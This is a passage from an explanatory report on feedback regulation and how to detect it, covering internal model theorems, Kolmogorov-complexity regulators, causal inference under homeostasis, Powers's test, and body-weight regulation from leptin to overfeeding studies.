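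A controller without memory cannot bring the error to zero in both mild and cold weather. It makes the same correction whenever the error is the same, so at zero error it always corrects by the same amount, say 4 °C. That is right if the weather cools the room by 4 °C, but too little if the weather cools it by 10 °C. To reach zero error in both cases, the controller needs an internal value that can stay at 4 or at 10 while the error is zero.

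When the error is zero, the stored correction follows the rule *u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ. A constant disturbance follows the same rule, *d*ₜ₊₁ = *d*ₜ. The stored correction is the *internal model*, a part of the controller that, without further input, changes in the same way as the disturbance.

Other disturbances need other internal models. If the weather cools the room by 1 °C more every hour, the integrator with *k* = ½ falls behind until the error reaches 2 °C. At that error, it raises the correction by 1 °C an hour, which matches the change in the weather. A second integrator, which stores the rate of change, can remove this error. To cancel a smooth daily cycle, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. An internal model may therefore be very simple. It covers only the type of disturbance that the controller cancels exactly, so the integrator contains no information about wind,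 windows or the time of year.

People often state the principle much more broadly, claiming that every feedback regulator must contain a model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation, warns that every word of such a claim needs qualification. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind a general version that Wonham and others developed later. Engineers call whatever the controller controls the "plant".

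| Assumption | In the heated room |
|---|---|
| An environment that nothing else influences acts on a plant. A controller observes the plant and acts on it. | The weather cools the room. The thermostat reads the temperature and heats the room. |
| From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there. | The room reaches 20 °C and stays there. |
| In the target states, changes in the controller no longer depend on the plant. | The stored correction stays at 10 °C without further readings. |
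| Once everything has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. | Each kind of constant weather goes with one stored correction and one room temperature. |

Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a map from the states of a larger system onto the states of a smaller one that stays correct as both change. Running the larger system for one step and then looking up the matching state of the smaller system must give the same result as looking up the matching state first and then running the smaller system for one step.

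The proof is short if the controller runs by itself in the target states, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state. The controller's state is one component of the whole system's state, so reading off that component gives a map of the right kind. The controller is therefore a model of the whole settled system, including the controller itself. If each state of the environment also occurs with only one state of the whole system, the environment's state determines the controller's state. The controller is then also a model of the environment, which is the usual conclusion of the principle.

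Baltieri and colleagues doubt both of these assumptions. Many working controllers never stop responding to the plant. If random draughts keep disturbing a room, a thermostat has to keep reading the temperature to hold it within a target range such as 19 to 21 °C. A simple on-off thermostat also falls outside the principle because, as Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, it has no integrator and does not achieve exact regulation, since the temperature keeps swinging.

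Baltieri and colleagues find the one-to-one assumption hard to motivate. It fails, for example, if the thermostat also displays a clock, because the same weather then occurs with many different clock states. The clock does not affect the heating, but the conclusion about the environment no longer follows from the theorem.

The assumptions are also weak in that they don't require the controller to do anything. Suppose a thick-walled room stays within its target range by itself and settles at one temperature for each kind of weather. A plastic box on the wall that has only one state and does nothing would satisfy all four assumptions. Under the theorem, the box would then be a model of the weather, with every kind of weather mapped to its single state. Baltieri and colleagues stress that a model in their sense is a relation between descriptions of two systems, and need not be a mechanism inside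 one of them. The principle is substantial only when different disturbances need different corrections, as in the argument about 4 and 10 °C.

Daisyworld meets this condition, since the mix of colours settles at a different value for each level of sunlight. In this limited sense, the daisies contain an internal model of a constant sun, which consists only of the areas they cover.

### Ruffini's algorithmic regulator

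Ruffini tries to avoid assuming linear systems or exact regulation, and measures success by how simple the regulator makes the record of the outcome. The paper is an October 2025 preprint, so its proofs deserve more checking than those of an established theorem.

The measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given record and then stops. Ruffini writes it as *K*(*x*), but this report uses *C*(*x*) to avoid confusion with the loop gain. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. Most sequences of a million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence can print them.

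Ruffini treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* as two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Let *x* be the record of the world's output with the regulator on, and *y* the record when the regulator sends only zeros. The gap is

Δ = *C*(*y*) − *C*(*x*)

and *R* counts as a good regulator if Δ is greater than zero. The information that the two programs share is

*M*(*W*:*R*) = *C*(*W*) + *C*(*R*) − *C*(*W*,*R*)

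where *C*(*W*,*R*) is the length of the shortest description of both together. Two copies of the same 1,000-bit program share about 1,000 bits, while two unrelated programs share almost none. Ruffini says that a regulator contains a model of the world if *M* is positive, apart from small error terms.

The argument also needs a prior probability for every possible pair of programs. Ruffini uses one that halves with each additional bit in the pair's shortest description. The main theorem then limits the probability of any particular pair, given the record *x*:

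*P*(*W*,*R* | *x*) ≤ *c* · 2^*M* · 2^−Δ

Here *c* is a constant that depends on the choice of computer. The proof has three steps:

1. Given the record, the probability of a pair that produces it is roughly 2 to the power *C*(*x*) − *C*(*W*,*R*), so pairs with long descriptions are unlikely.
2. By the definition of shared information, *C*(*W*,*R*) equals *C*(*W*) + *C*(*R*) − *M*.
3. The world program can produce *y* when the regulator is off, so *C*(*W*) is at least *C*(*y*), apart from a constant. The exponent is therefore at most *M* − Δ − *C*(*R*), and leaving out *C*(*R*) gives the bound.

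If Δ is 20 bits and the programs share nothing, the pair's probability is at most *c* divided by about a million. If they share 10 bits, the limit is *c* divided by about a thousand, and if they share 20 bits, it is *c*.

Ruffini writes that a simple record alone "does not prove high M(W:R)". A simple world with a simple regulator produces a simple record even if the two have nothing in common. The comparison with the regulator off is meant to exclude such worlds, because a world that can produce a complex record must itself be complex. An observer who has seen only the steady outcome can't make this comparison.

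Even with the comparison, the bound applies to one pair at a time. Ruffini also claims that all pairs whose shared information falls at least *k* bits short of Δ have a combined probability of at most a constant times 2^−*k*. That claim would justify the paper's conclusion that a regulator with a large Δ very probably carries information about its world, but it does not follow from the bound on single pairs, because many small probabilities can add up to a large one. In a lottery with a million tickets, for example, each ticket may have a one-in-a-million chance even though one of them is certain to win.

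Δ can be very large even when the regulator has no information about what it regulates. For example, the static from a radio is as complex as a long series of coin tosses, but someone can press the mute button and reduce it to silence without any information about it.

A small change to one of Ruffini's examples makes this precise. The world contains a string *z* of *N* random bits. It prints *N* zeros if the regulator's first signal is 1, and *z* otherwise. The regulator sends 1 at every step. The record's complexity is then close to zero with the regulator on and about *N* with it off, so Δ is about *N*, while the shared information is close to zero.

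There is one such world for each string *z*, and about 2^*N* of these strings are nearly incompressible. The description of each pair needs about *N* bits for *z*, so its probability is a constant times 2^−*N*, as the theorem allows. Together, the pairs have a probability of about

2^*N* × constant × 2^−*N* = constant

This constant may be small, because describing the mute button and the regulator takes some bits. But it does not shrink as *N* grows, whereas Ruffini's claim requires the total to fall in proportion to 2^−*N*. The claim about all pairs together is therefore false as stated, although the bound on each pair still holds.

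The same gap appears in the argument in the paper's appendix that long programs are exponentially unlikely explanations of a record. The argument's limit on the number of programs of each length doubles with every extra bit, while the probability of each program halves, so multiplying the two gives a constant instead of the exponential decline that the paper states.

This prior still lets us compare particular explanations. If two pairs of world program and regulator fit the record, and the pairs have equally complex world programs and equally complex regulators, the pair whose program and regulator share more information is more probable. An observer who has seen both records must also account for how surprising the second one was. Ruffini notes that the theorem's probability is conditional on *x* alone and that the run with the regulator off only supplies a minimum for *C*(*W*).

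Δ is also hard to measure, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every record. Ruffini suggests compressing both records with the same software and comparing the lengths. Each compressed length is an upper limit on that record's complexity, but the difference between two upper limits can be too large or too small. For example, if the world's output comes from a short random-number generator, ordinary compression software will fail to compress it. The regulator may then appear to achieve a large gap even though both records are simple.

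### The regulator is an assumption

None of these results proves that a lasting outcome requires a regulator. Ashby's table already lists the responses a regulator can make. Conant and Ashby write that the sets of system states, regulator actions and outcomes are "presumed given". Baltieri and colleagues begin with a controller, a plant and an environment. Ruffini begins with two programs, one of which an experimenter can switch off. Virgo and colleagues also take the controller and the environment as given in their theorem about the beliefs an observer can attribute to a regulator.

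Persistence doesn't establish the division into parts, because someone can draw that division even where there is no separate regulator. In the marble example, we can call the bowl the regulator and the sideways force it exerts on the marble its action. Each position of the marble goes with one force, so the bowl has the kind of mapping that Conant and Ashby call a model. Without the bowl, the marble may roll over uneven ground and leave a more complex record than it did at rest. The bowl would then also count as a good regulator on Ruffini's definition, although it keeps the same shape wherever the marble is.

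The theorems are more useful once an investigator has other reasons to suspect a regulator. Suppose a variable returns exactly to its old value despite a lasting disturbance that would move it if nothing opposed it. Something must then be making a correction that persists after the error is gone, so it makes sense to look for a quantity that accumulates while the error lasts and then stays constant. Baltieri and colleagues mention that biologists already use the internal model principle to study how organisms, including bacteria, adapt perfectly to a lasting change.

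## How can a regulating part be found?

A good regulator leaves almost no correlation between its action and the variable it holds steady, so searching existing records for something that rises and falls with the outcome usually fails to find it.

### Why correlations mislead

Economists call this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat. Washington Monthly quotes a version from the blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative, in which a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver on a hilly road. The road and the pedal both go up and down, but the speed stays the same, so the passenger could easily conclude that neither hills nor pedals affect speed.

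Let *x* be the number of km/h by which the car falls short of its usual speed. Let *d* be the shortfall that the slope would cause by itself (negative when the road runs downhill), *u* the speed that the driver restores with the pedal, and *e* the effect of gusts of wind:

*x* = *d* − *u* + *e*

Suppose *d* has a standard deviation of 10 and *e* of 1, and the gusts are independent of the slope. A perfect driver sets *u* = *d*, which leaves *x* = *e*. The shortfall then has a standard deviation of 1 km/h, compared with about 10 if the pedal were fixed. The pedal and slope have a correlation of 1, but neither is correlated with the speed. Yet both affect the speed, since a little more pedal at any moment would make the car go faster.

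A regression that includes both causes doesn't help. It fits *x* as *ad* + *bu*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers that give the best estimate. Because *u* always equals *d*, the estimate is (*a* + *b*)*d*, and the data determine only that *a* + *b* = 0. The true values, 1 and −1, fit no better than 0 and 0, or 5 and −5.

According to the blog post, watching an unskilled driver does not solve the problem either. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion about a homeowner who sets the heating each morning by the temperature outside, with some random error. In the car, a clumsy foot would likewise add a random error *s*, so that *u* = *d* + *s*. Because each error is a small accidental experiment with the pedal, a regression on slope and pedal recovers the true values of 1 and −1, given enough data.

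Which of them is right depends on why the pedal doesn't exactly match the slope. Suppose the driver feels the gusts, which the passenger cannot measure, and corrects half of their effect. Then *u* = *d* + *e*/2, so *x* = *e*/2. Since *u* − *d* is also *e*/2, *x* = *u* − *d* in every reading. The regression fits the data perfectly but gets both signs wrong, so pressing the pedal seems to slow the car down. Feedback regulators tend to create this situation because they respond to deviations from any cause, including causes nobody recorded.

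In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a regulator that had no information about the disturbance. It changed its action at a rate proportional to the error, like the integral term in a heating controller. The disturbance varied smoothly over about a second, a hundred times more slowly than the regulator responded, and the simulation covered 1,000 seconds.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
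|---|---|---|
| Action and outcome | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and outcome | Yes | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | No, only through the outcome | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in runs of this length. Directly linked variables therefore have correlations near zero, while variables with no direct link are almost perfectly correlated.

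The missing correlation between action and outcome is not a coincidence. In this regulator the error is proportional to the rate at which the action *u* is changing. If *u* ends where it began, it has no correlation with its own rate of change, because

∫ *u* (*du*/*dt*) *dt* = ½(*u*²ₑₙ𝒹 − *u*²ₛₜₐᵣₜ) = 0

Put more simply, the action passes through each high or low value as often on the way up as on the way down.

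More complete records help less than one might expect. In another run, Kennaway assumed that an observer could measure 90 per cent of the variation in the disturbance. The sum of the action and the whole disturbance gives the outcome exactly, but the sum of the action and the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with the outcome. This is because the unmeasured part, though small compared with the whole disturbance, was about seven times as large as the deviations that remained after regulation.

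Kennaway notes that a ball in a bowl produces a different pattern, because the force pushing it back is proportional to its displacement, so the two correlate strongly. This difference could help tell passive stability from regulation, but only if the regulator has an integral term, since the correction in a proportional loop with a fixed set point is also proportional to the deviation.

### Causation without correlation

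Computer programs that infer causes from data usually represent variables as points and causal influences as arrows between them. They assume the *causal Markov condition*, which implies that variables with no causal connection are uncorrelated, and the *faithfulness* condition, which says that causally connected variables are correlated unless the pattern of arrows itself implies otherwise. A skilled driver violates faithfulness. Given the passenger's data, such a program would repeat the passenger's mistake of connecting the slope to the pedal and leaving the speed unconnected.

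Defenders of faithfulness reply that causal effects rarely cancel exactly. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) gives the example of someone whose exercise burns calories but also makes them eat more. Let *α* be the direct effect of exercise on net calories, *β* the effect of exercise on eating, and *γ* the effect of eating on net calories. The total effect is zero only if *α* = −*βγ*. A slight change in any of the three numbers would make exercise and net calories correlated again, so exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence.

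Weinberger argues that this defence does not cover homeostasis. A regulator's correction keeps changing for as long as a deviation remains, so it is not a second effect that happens to be the right size. For example, an integral controller ends with no error whether it removes half of the error every hour or a third. Kennaway similarly found that the pattern of correlations persists when the regulator's settings change.

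Weinberger also shows how to represent feedback over time, which ordinary causal graphs cannot do because they do not allow loops. His models use a framework by Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon that treats a variable's rate of change as a separate variable. A special arrow leads from the current rate to the variable's next value. In the heated room, the current temperature affects the boiler, the boiler affects how fast the temperature changes, and that rate helps determine the temperature a minute later. The loop becomes a chain that only runs forward in time. In such a chain for Watt's steam engine governor, a causal path leads from a brief change in the engine's load to the engine's speed a hundred steps later, but the two are uncorrelated because the governor has had time to correct the speed.

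The timing of a measurement can change which effects it finds, as the introductory example in Weinberger's *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025) shows. Suppose that 10 litres of water a minute run into a bathtub, and that the drain lets out half a litre a minute for every centimetre of depth. The water settles at 20 cm. If someone doubles the size of the drain, the outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute, the depth falls to 10 cm, and the outflow returns to 10 litres a minute. Measurements taken after a few seconds will show that the drain affects the outflow, while measurements taken an hour later will show that it affects only the depth. Weinberger sees no contradiction, because the outflow now and the outflow in an hour are different variables.

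Kennaway concludes that no method that requires faithfulness can work on control systems. Weinberger thinks such methods can still give a correct model if it describes the right timescale. Turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat does not change the room's long-run temperature, so a long-run model correctly omits the arrow from the oven to the temperature. This is a good defence of using the model for prediction, but it does not help anyone find the thermostat, which is why the arrow is missing. Faster measurements may not reveal the thermostat either. When Kennaway made the disturbance vary ten times faster than the regulator could respond, the action still had no correlation with the outcome. A safer approach is to disturb the system deliberately.

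### Powers's test

William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, treated the missing effect as a clue. Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues (1992), in *Social Control*, a collection of email discussions, include his criterion. If A controls B, then A changes its action in response to any disturbance of B so as to prevent B from changing much. His *test for the controlled variable* turns this criterion into a procedure, which an investigator can carry out in six steps:

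1. Guess which variable the regulator holds steady.
2. Disturb that variable in a way whose effect is well understood.
3. Predict how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Compare the prediction with what happens.
5. If the variable moves much less than predicted, look for something that changed so as to oppose the disturbance.
6. Block that opposing action and repeat the disturbance.

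Suppose an investigator runs a fan heater in a room and the temperature rises by only 0.5 °C. In an identical room next door, where the boiler runs at a fixed output, the same heater raises the temperature by 5 °C. The heating formula *e* = *d*/(1 + *K*) gives 1 + *K* = 5/0.5 = 10, so the loop gain *K* is 9. Something must have offset the other 4.5 °C in the first room, and the gas meter shows that its boiler has been burning less. The investigator then locks that boiler at the output it had before the fan heater was switched on, and runs the heater again. If the room now warms by 5 °C, the boiler's response explains the whole difference. If it warms by only 2.5 °C, a loop with a gain of 1 is still operating, perhaps because an occupant opens a window when the room gets warm.

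This last step resembles Ruffini's comparison of records made with the regulator on and off, except that the investigator first had to find out what to switch off. It also protects against a bad prediction. If thick stone walls absorb most of the heat, the fan heater might warm the room by only 0.5 °C even without a regulator, and locking the boiler would make no difference.

The investigator has to block the opposing action rather than hold the variable fixed. If a powerful second machine held the room at exactly 20 °C, the thermostat would have no error to respond to. Likewise, if someone doubles the bathtub's drain but uses a second tap to keep the water at 20 cm, the outflow stays at 20 litres a minute and no longer matches the original tap. Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, argues that some systems in equilibrium therefore need two incompatible causal models, one for when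 somebody fixes a variable and one for when it is free to vary.

The guess in the first step may also be wrong. Kennaway points out that a candle next to a thermostat cools the rest of the room. Suppose the candle would warm the thermostat by 2 °C and have no noticeable effect elsewhere. With a gain of 9, the thermostat ends up only 0.2 °C warmer, because the boiler cuts back until the room is 1.8 °C colder. An investigator who thought the heating controlled the room's average temperature would see that average change for no apparent reason, while the temperature at the thermostat would pass the test. To separate the two guesses, the investigator needs a disturbance that affects the candidates differently. An open window might not work, because it could cool the thermostat and the rest of the room equally.

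Kennaway adds that someone who saw the furnace slow down whenever a candle was burning might look for a candle detector. There is none, because the thermostat responds only to its own temperature.

The disturbance must also be one that the regulator can handle. A large one may push the actuator to its limit, and a very brief one may be over before the correction begins. In either case the variable moves about as far as it would without a regulator, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

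Once the variable is known, the investigator can look for a set point. The psychologist Rick Marken, who worked with Powers, suggests in *Social Control* looking for the level at which nothing acts to change the variable. In the shared office, the cooler is idle at 16 °C and the heater at 26 °C, so testing the machines separately reveals the two targets behind the room's steady 20 °C.

Some regulators have no set point to find. Weinberger notes that the steady speed of an engine with a Watt governor falls slightly as its load increases. Textbook equations for the governor include a "desired speed", but he argues that this term just stands for whatever speed the engine settles at, and that no part of the governor stores it.

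Powers applied the same reasoning to people in a 1978 study, described in The Psychologist, in which participants used a joystick to control a cursor. His theory predicts that when people control a perception well, there is no reliable statistical relationship between what they perceive and what they do. It also predicts that a computer model can reproduce a particular person's behaviour, a stricter requirement than matching a group average. Kennaway cites Powers's study as experimental support for the first prediction. Cursor tracking suits the test unusually well because the experimenter can program the disturbance and so knows exactly where the cursor would go if the participant did nothing. Outside the laboratory, what would happen if nobody acted is often the hardest quantity to estimate.

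### Removing the part

Researchers need to suspect a particular action before they can test it by blocking it. Physiologists often had no such suspicion, so they removed organs and watched what went wrong. In 1889, Joseph von Mering and Oskar Minkowski removed the whole pancreas from dogs in Strasbourg. Physicians then knew the pancreas mainly as a source of digestive juice. The dogs developed severe diabetes and passed urine full of sugar. The kidneys excrete much sugar only when the blood contains too much, so the pancreas must have been helping to keep the level down.

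Tying off the ducts that carry digestive juice from the pancreas to the gut does not cause diabetes, so the operation probably did not cause it by depriving the gut of juice. Minkowski also grafted a piece of pancreas under a dog's skin before removing the rest, and the dog did not become diabetic until he took out the graft. The graft could not send juice to the gut, so it presumably acted through the blood.

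These experiments showed that something from the pancreas lowers blood sugar, but not that the pancreas regulates it, because a part that supplied a constant amount of the same substance would have produced the same results. The heated room, again with a gain of 9, shows what the investigator should look for instead.

| What the investigator does | Immediate change | Effect of a later 5 °C disturbance |
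|---|---|---|
| Removes a small heater whose fixed output is worth 6 °C | 0.6 °C colder | 0.5 °C |
| Disconnects the thermostat and leaves the boiler at its present output | None | 5 °C |
| Removes the boiler, which was supplying 15 °C of warmth | 15 °C colder | 5 °C |

The sign of a missing regulator is that later disturbances have a larger effect. The immediate change in the variable when a part is removed is a poor guide. Disconnecting the thermostat has no visible effect until the weather changes. Similarly, Cannon's animals lived quietly without their sympathetic chain and showed the loss mainly under stress. Removing the boiler has a dramatic effect, but so would removing any large source of heat from a house that had no thermostat.

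Removing an animal's pancreas, like removing the boiler from a heating system, eliminates both the supply and the ability to adjust it, so the removal alone doesn't show that the pancreas regulates blood sugar. When people whose insulin-producing cells have died inject the same dose every day regardless of what they eat, their blood sugar can still climb after a large meal and fall dangerously low after a missed one. A constant supply of insulin lowers their average blood sugar but doesn't replace the regulation, so they have to match the dose to their meals.

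### Backups and diffuse loops

Minkowski's graft also showed that a piece of the pancreas can be enough to prevent diabetes, so if he and von Mering had removed only half of each dog's pancreas, they might have concluded that the organ had nothing to do with blood sugar. Similarly, most people who donate a kidney remain healthy because the other kidney is enough, but that doesn't mean kidneys are useless.

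Suppose two independent thermostats, each with its own heater and a gain of 9, control the same room. Their gains add up to 18, so a disturbance of 5 °C moves the temperature by 5/19, or 0.26 °C. If the investigator removes either one, the temperature moves by 0.5 °C. Each thermostat therefore looks almost dispensable, but the temperature would move by the full 5 °C if both were removed.

With both thermostats connected, each heater corrects about 2.4 °C of the disturbance. With only one connected, its heater corrects 4.5 °C. An investigator can therefore measure how much the remaining parts correct and discover a backup that measuring only the outcome, here the temperature, would miss.

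Even this fails if the backup was idle to begin with. An emergency heater that starts only below 15 °C does not show up in the records of an ordinary winter. An investigator can detect it by removing the main boiler and seeing the room stop cooling at around 15 °C. Removing parts in combination is a more general solution, but the work grows quickly, since ten candidate parts give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Physiologists looking for the signal that might regulate body weight could not rely on removal alone.

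In other cases there is no separate part to remove. Removing one daisy from Daisyworld, for example, makes no noticeable difference. When a loop is spread over many similar parts, an investigator can try cutting a link instead, as Watson and Lovelock did when they made every daisy grey.

A similar difficulty arises in some compact machines. The arms of the Watt governor both measure the engine's speed and move the steam valve, so removing the sensor also removes the actuator. But an experimenter can still disconnect the rod between the arms and the valve. The arms then still respond to the engine's speed but no longer affect it.

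### When nobody can switch the system off

Researchers cannot remove a country's families or courts to see which outcomes change. They have no identical second country for comparison, and people who know about an experiment may behave differently because of it. But researchers can still apply Powers's criterion to claims about society. In *Social Control*, Powers tested the claim that society controls what people think by asking whether society would act to restore his old thought if he changed his mind. He doubted that it could even know what he was thinking. His question is useful because it requires anyone who claims that a society regulates something to name the variable and the action that opposes a change in it.

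Powers wrote that no "superordinate system" regulates the interactions between organisms, and that these interactions are limited but not controlled. This seems too strong, because the two machines in the shared office have no supervisor, yet together they would pass Powers's test.

Historical events can sometimes take the place of an experiment. The most useful are those that suddenly remove one influence on the outcome. For example, the repeal of Romania's abortion ban ended the state's pressure for more births but left families' own efforts in place.

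The Swiss National Bank was a publicly known regulator of an exchange rate. From September 2011 it kept the euro from falling below 1.20 Swiss francs by buying foreign currency whenever necessary. Its growing foreign reserves, like the gas meter in the heated house, showed how much buying this took. Someone who looked only at the exchange rate might have thought that the market had calmed down. When the bank gave up the limit on 15 January 2015, the euro fell to around one franc the same day. The size of the fall does not cleanly measure the effect of the bank's buying, because the bank stopped when it expected the pressure on the franc to grow.

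A regulator that reaches its limit can be just as informative as one that disappears. On a very steep hill, the driver in the blog post presses the pedal to the floor and the car still slows down. This shows that the driver was trying to hold the speed and had no more power to use, though the passenger could mistake it for proof that the pedal slows the car. *Washington Monthly* applies the same reasoning to election campaigns. A tactic that campaigns use only when desperate will tend to accompany defeat, even if it wins votes.

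Differences between places can provide the prediction that the third step of Powers's test requires. If a drought hits two similar districts and only one has a grain reserve, prices in the district without a reserve suggest how far prices in the other would have risen without its reserve. The comparison is weaker if the district built its reserve because it was more exposed to drought. Researchers look for differences that arose for unrelated reasons, as Duranton and Turner did when they used old railway lines and expedition routes to study new roads. For the same reason, a regulator that stops because of a breakdown or a court ruling on another matter provides better evidence than one that somebody chose to switch off.

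## Is stable body weight a sign of a regulator?

Many adults weigh nearly the same from year to year, although they eat different amounts every day. Physiologists took this as a sign that something regulates body fat, and in 1994 a research team identified a hormone that helps regulate it. Physiologists still disagree about whether the body has a set point for fat.

In *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011) calculate how closely a typical man's food intake matches the energy he uses. An average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses 5,180 megajoules (MJ) a year, or about 14 MJ a day, and gains about half a kilogram over the year. If this is fat tissue, it contains about 350 grams of pure fat, which stores 39 MJ per kilogram. He has therefore eaten about 14 MJ more than he used, which is one day's food, or 0.27 per cent of the energy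 he used that year.

Lund, Lund and colleagues (2020), in *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*, get a similar figure of 0.2 per cent from the 10 kg that people often gain in midlife, and take this accuracy as a sign of regulation. As with the heated room, a small error is evidence of regulation only if it would have been much larger without a regulator. Physiologists began looking for the regulator long before they had settled whether this was so.

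### A signal from fat

In 1953 the physiologist G. C. Kennedy proposed that fat tissue releases a signal, and that the brain compares this signal with a target. If the two differed, the brain would change how much the animal eats or how much energy it uses until they matched. The proposal included every part of a heating loop, but Kennedy had found neither the signal nor the target.

Rats with damage to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, may overeat and become obese. In 1959 the physiologist G. R. Hervey surgically joined pairs of rats so that some blood passed between them, and damaged the hypothalamus of one rat in each pair. That rat overate and grew fat, while its partner ate little and became very thin. The fat rat's blood seemed to carry something that suppresses eating but that its own damaged brain no longer responded to. If the partner had eaten little because it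 was getting enough nutrients from the fat rat's blood, it should not have wasted away.

Douglas Coleman, a biochemist at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, used the same operation on two strains of very fat mice, called *obese* and *diabetes*, each with a mutation in a single gene. *The Role of Leptin in the Development of Energy Homeostatic Systems* describes the result he published in 1973. When he joined an *obese* mouse to a *diabetes* mouse, the *obese* mouse ate so little that it starved, while the *diabetes* mouse did not change.

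Coleman concluded that obese mice don't make enough of the signal but respond to it, whereas diabetes mice make it but cannot respond. The obese mice must have been able to respond, because something in the other mouse's blood stopped them eating, and the diabetes mice must have made the signal, because they passed it on. He could work out which part of the loop had failed in each strain without knowing what the signal was.

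In 1994 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identified the gene that is faulty in obese mice and the hormone it encodes, leptin. According to *Hypothalamic obesity*, a 2026 review, fat cells release leptin in proportion to the body's fat, and giving leptin to the obese mice reverses their obesity. Diabetes mice turned out to have a faulty leptin receptor gene, as Coleman's reasoning implied.

Doctors soon found a mutation in the human leptin gene in children who became severely obese very early in life. *The Genetic Basis of Obesity and Related Metabolic Diseases in Humans* reports that treatment with manufactured leptin succeeded. Like the pancreas experiments, this result shows that people need the hormone, but not that the hormone regulates anything. Mice provide better evidence of a feedback loop. When they are underfed, their leptin falls, and they then overeat when food returns.

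Most people with obesity have no such mutation. Still, the inference from steady weight to a signal in the blood led to a real discovery, because Hervey and Coleman studied animals in which the feedback loop had failed rather than animals whose weight was steady.

### The Minnesota starvation study

Near the end of the Second World War, the physiologist Ancel Keys studied the effects of hunger on male volunteers at the University of Minnesota. *How dieting might make some fatter*, which bases a model on a later analysis of his data, reports that 32 men completed 24 weeks of semistarvation and 12 weeks of controlled refeeding. Keys's team followed 12 of them for another eight weeks, when they could eat as much as they liked.

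The men lost about a quarter of their weight, and the loss levelled off before the semistarvation ended. Once the restrictions were lifted, they ate more than they had before the experiment and gained weight rapidly, and their body fat rose above its original level. Speakman and colleagues treat this as evidence of active control, because the men's intake seemed to depend on how much tissue they had lost.

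Yet the overshoot doesn't fit Kennedy's proposal well, because if the brain were correcting a shortage of fat, hunger should have returned to normal once the fat was back. Perhaps muscle and other lean tissue recovered more slowly than fat, and the men kept overeating until it caught up. *Collateral fattening in body composition autoregulation* describes the extra fat as a by-product of restoring lean tissue. In terms of Powers's test, the investigators may have guessed the wrong controlled variable. Months of hunger could also have changed how the men felt about food, and Speakman and colleagues report that the reanalysis found this about as important as the loss of tissue.

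### A lake that stays level

A lake can stay at the same level even though nothing measures it. In Speakman and colleagues' example, rain feeds the lake, and water flows out faster when it is deeper at the outlet. If rainfall increases, the lake rises until outflow matches inflow, then stays at the new level.

A body has a similar link between its stores and its outflow. A heavier person uses more energy, because there is more tissue to maintain and more mass to move. Let *W* be weight in kilograms, *I* the energy eaten per day and *a* the energy that each kilogram of body weight uses per day. Half a kilogram of fat tissue stored about 14 MJ in the earlier example, so a kilogram stores about 28. Weight then changes according to

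28 *dW*/*dt* = *I* − *aW*

and settles at *I*/*a*. This is a settling point, and like the marble in its bowl it needs no regulator.

Speakman and colleagues imagine someone who weighs 70 kg and both eats and uses 12 MJ a day. If energy use is proportional to weight, *a* is 12/70, or 0.17. On a diet of 9 MJ a day, this person loses weight more and more slowly and settles at 52.5 kg. If they go back to eating 12 MJ a day, their weight returns to 70 kg. In both directions, the remaining difference halves about every 16 weeks. The equation contains no target weight, though an observer could easily think the body was returning to one.

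The equation also implies that a yearly error as small as 0.27 per cent doesn't show that anyone's appetite is accurate. Once weight has settled, intake equals use, whatever the weight. If the same person ate a tenth more for life, they would settle at 77 kg, and the yearly error would again be close to zero.

A variable diet doesn't need a regulator to correct it either. Suppose daily intake varies at random around an average of 12 MJ, with a standard deviation of 3 MJ. If energy use always stayed at 12 MJ, weight would have a spread of about 6.5 kg after ten years. If energy use changes with weight as in the equation, the spread never exceeds about 1 kg. Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani (2025), in *Body weight regulation models in humans*, note that most adults' weight fluctuates by less than 5 per cent, and that one can explain this without any feedback on eating or energy use beyond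 the passive effect of weight. Average intake must stay fairly steady, but habit and an unchanging food supply might be enough to keep it steady.

### Evidence of an active response

The passive account can be tested, because it predicts how fast weight should return after a disturbance. Lund and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of identical twins each ate a total surplus of 84,000 kilocalories, about a month's food for the 70 kg person, and gained about 8 kg. After four months of living normally, they had lost 7 of the 8 kg. With the numbers above, the passive account predicts a loss of only about 4 kg. In a 1995 study that Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues cite, within six weeks of the end of overfeeding, people had lost 55 per cent of the weight they had gained. The passive account predicts about 23 per cent.

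Something probably made these people eat less or use more energy than they had at the same weight before. Let *g* be the amount by which daily intake falls for each extra kilogram of weight, so that

*I* = *A* − *gW*

where *A* depends on everything else that affects eating, such as the price and taste of food. Weight now settles at

*W*∗ = *A* / (*a* + *g*)

A constant disturbance moves this value only 1/(1 + *g*/*a*) as far as it would if *g* were 0. The ratio *g*/*a* is therefore the loop gain *K* of the heating formula, and the return is 1 + *K* times as fast. The twins' excess weight halved about every six weeks instead of every 16, which implies a gain of nearly 2.

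That figure is rough because energy use is not strictly proportional to weight, some of what people gain in a few weeks of overeating is water, and the volunteers may have wanted to lose weight. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues therefore emphasize studies of SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that make the kidneys excrete glucose. People taking them lose energy in their urine without noticing, yet lose less weight than expected from that loss. Since they are not dieting, the usual reasons for breaking a diet don't apply.

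Even a well-measured gain does not show that the brain stores a target. Suppose it does, and call the target *r*. Intake might then follow

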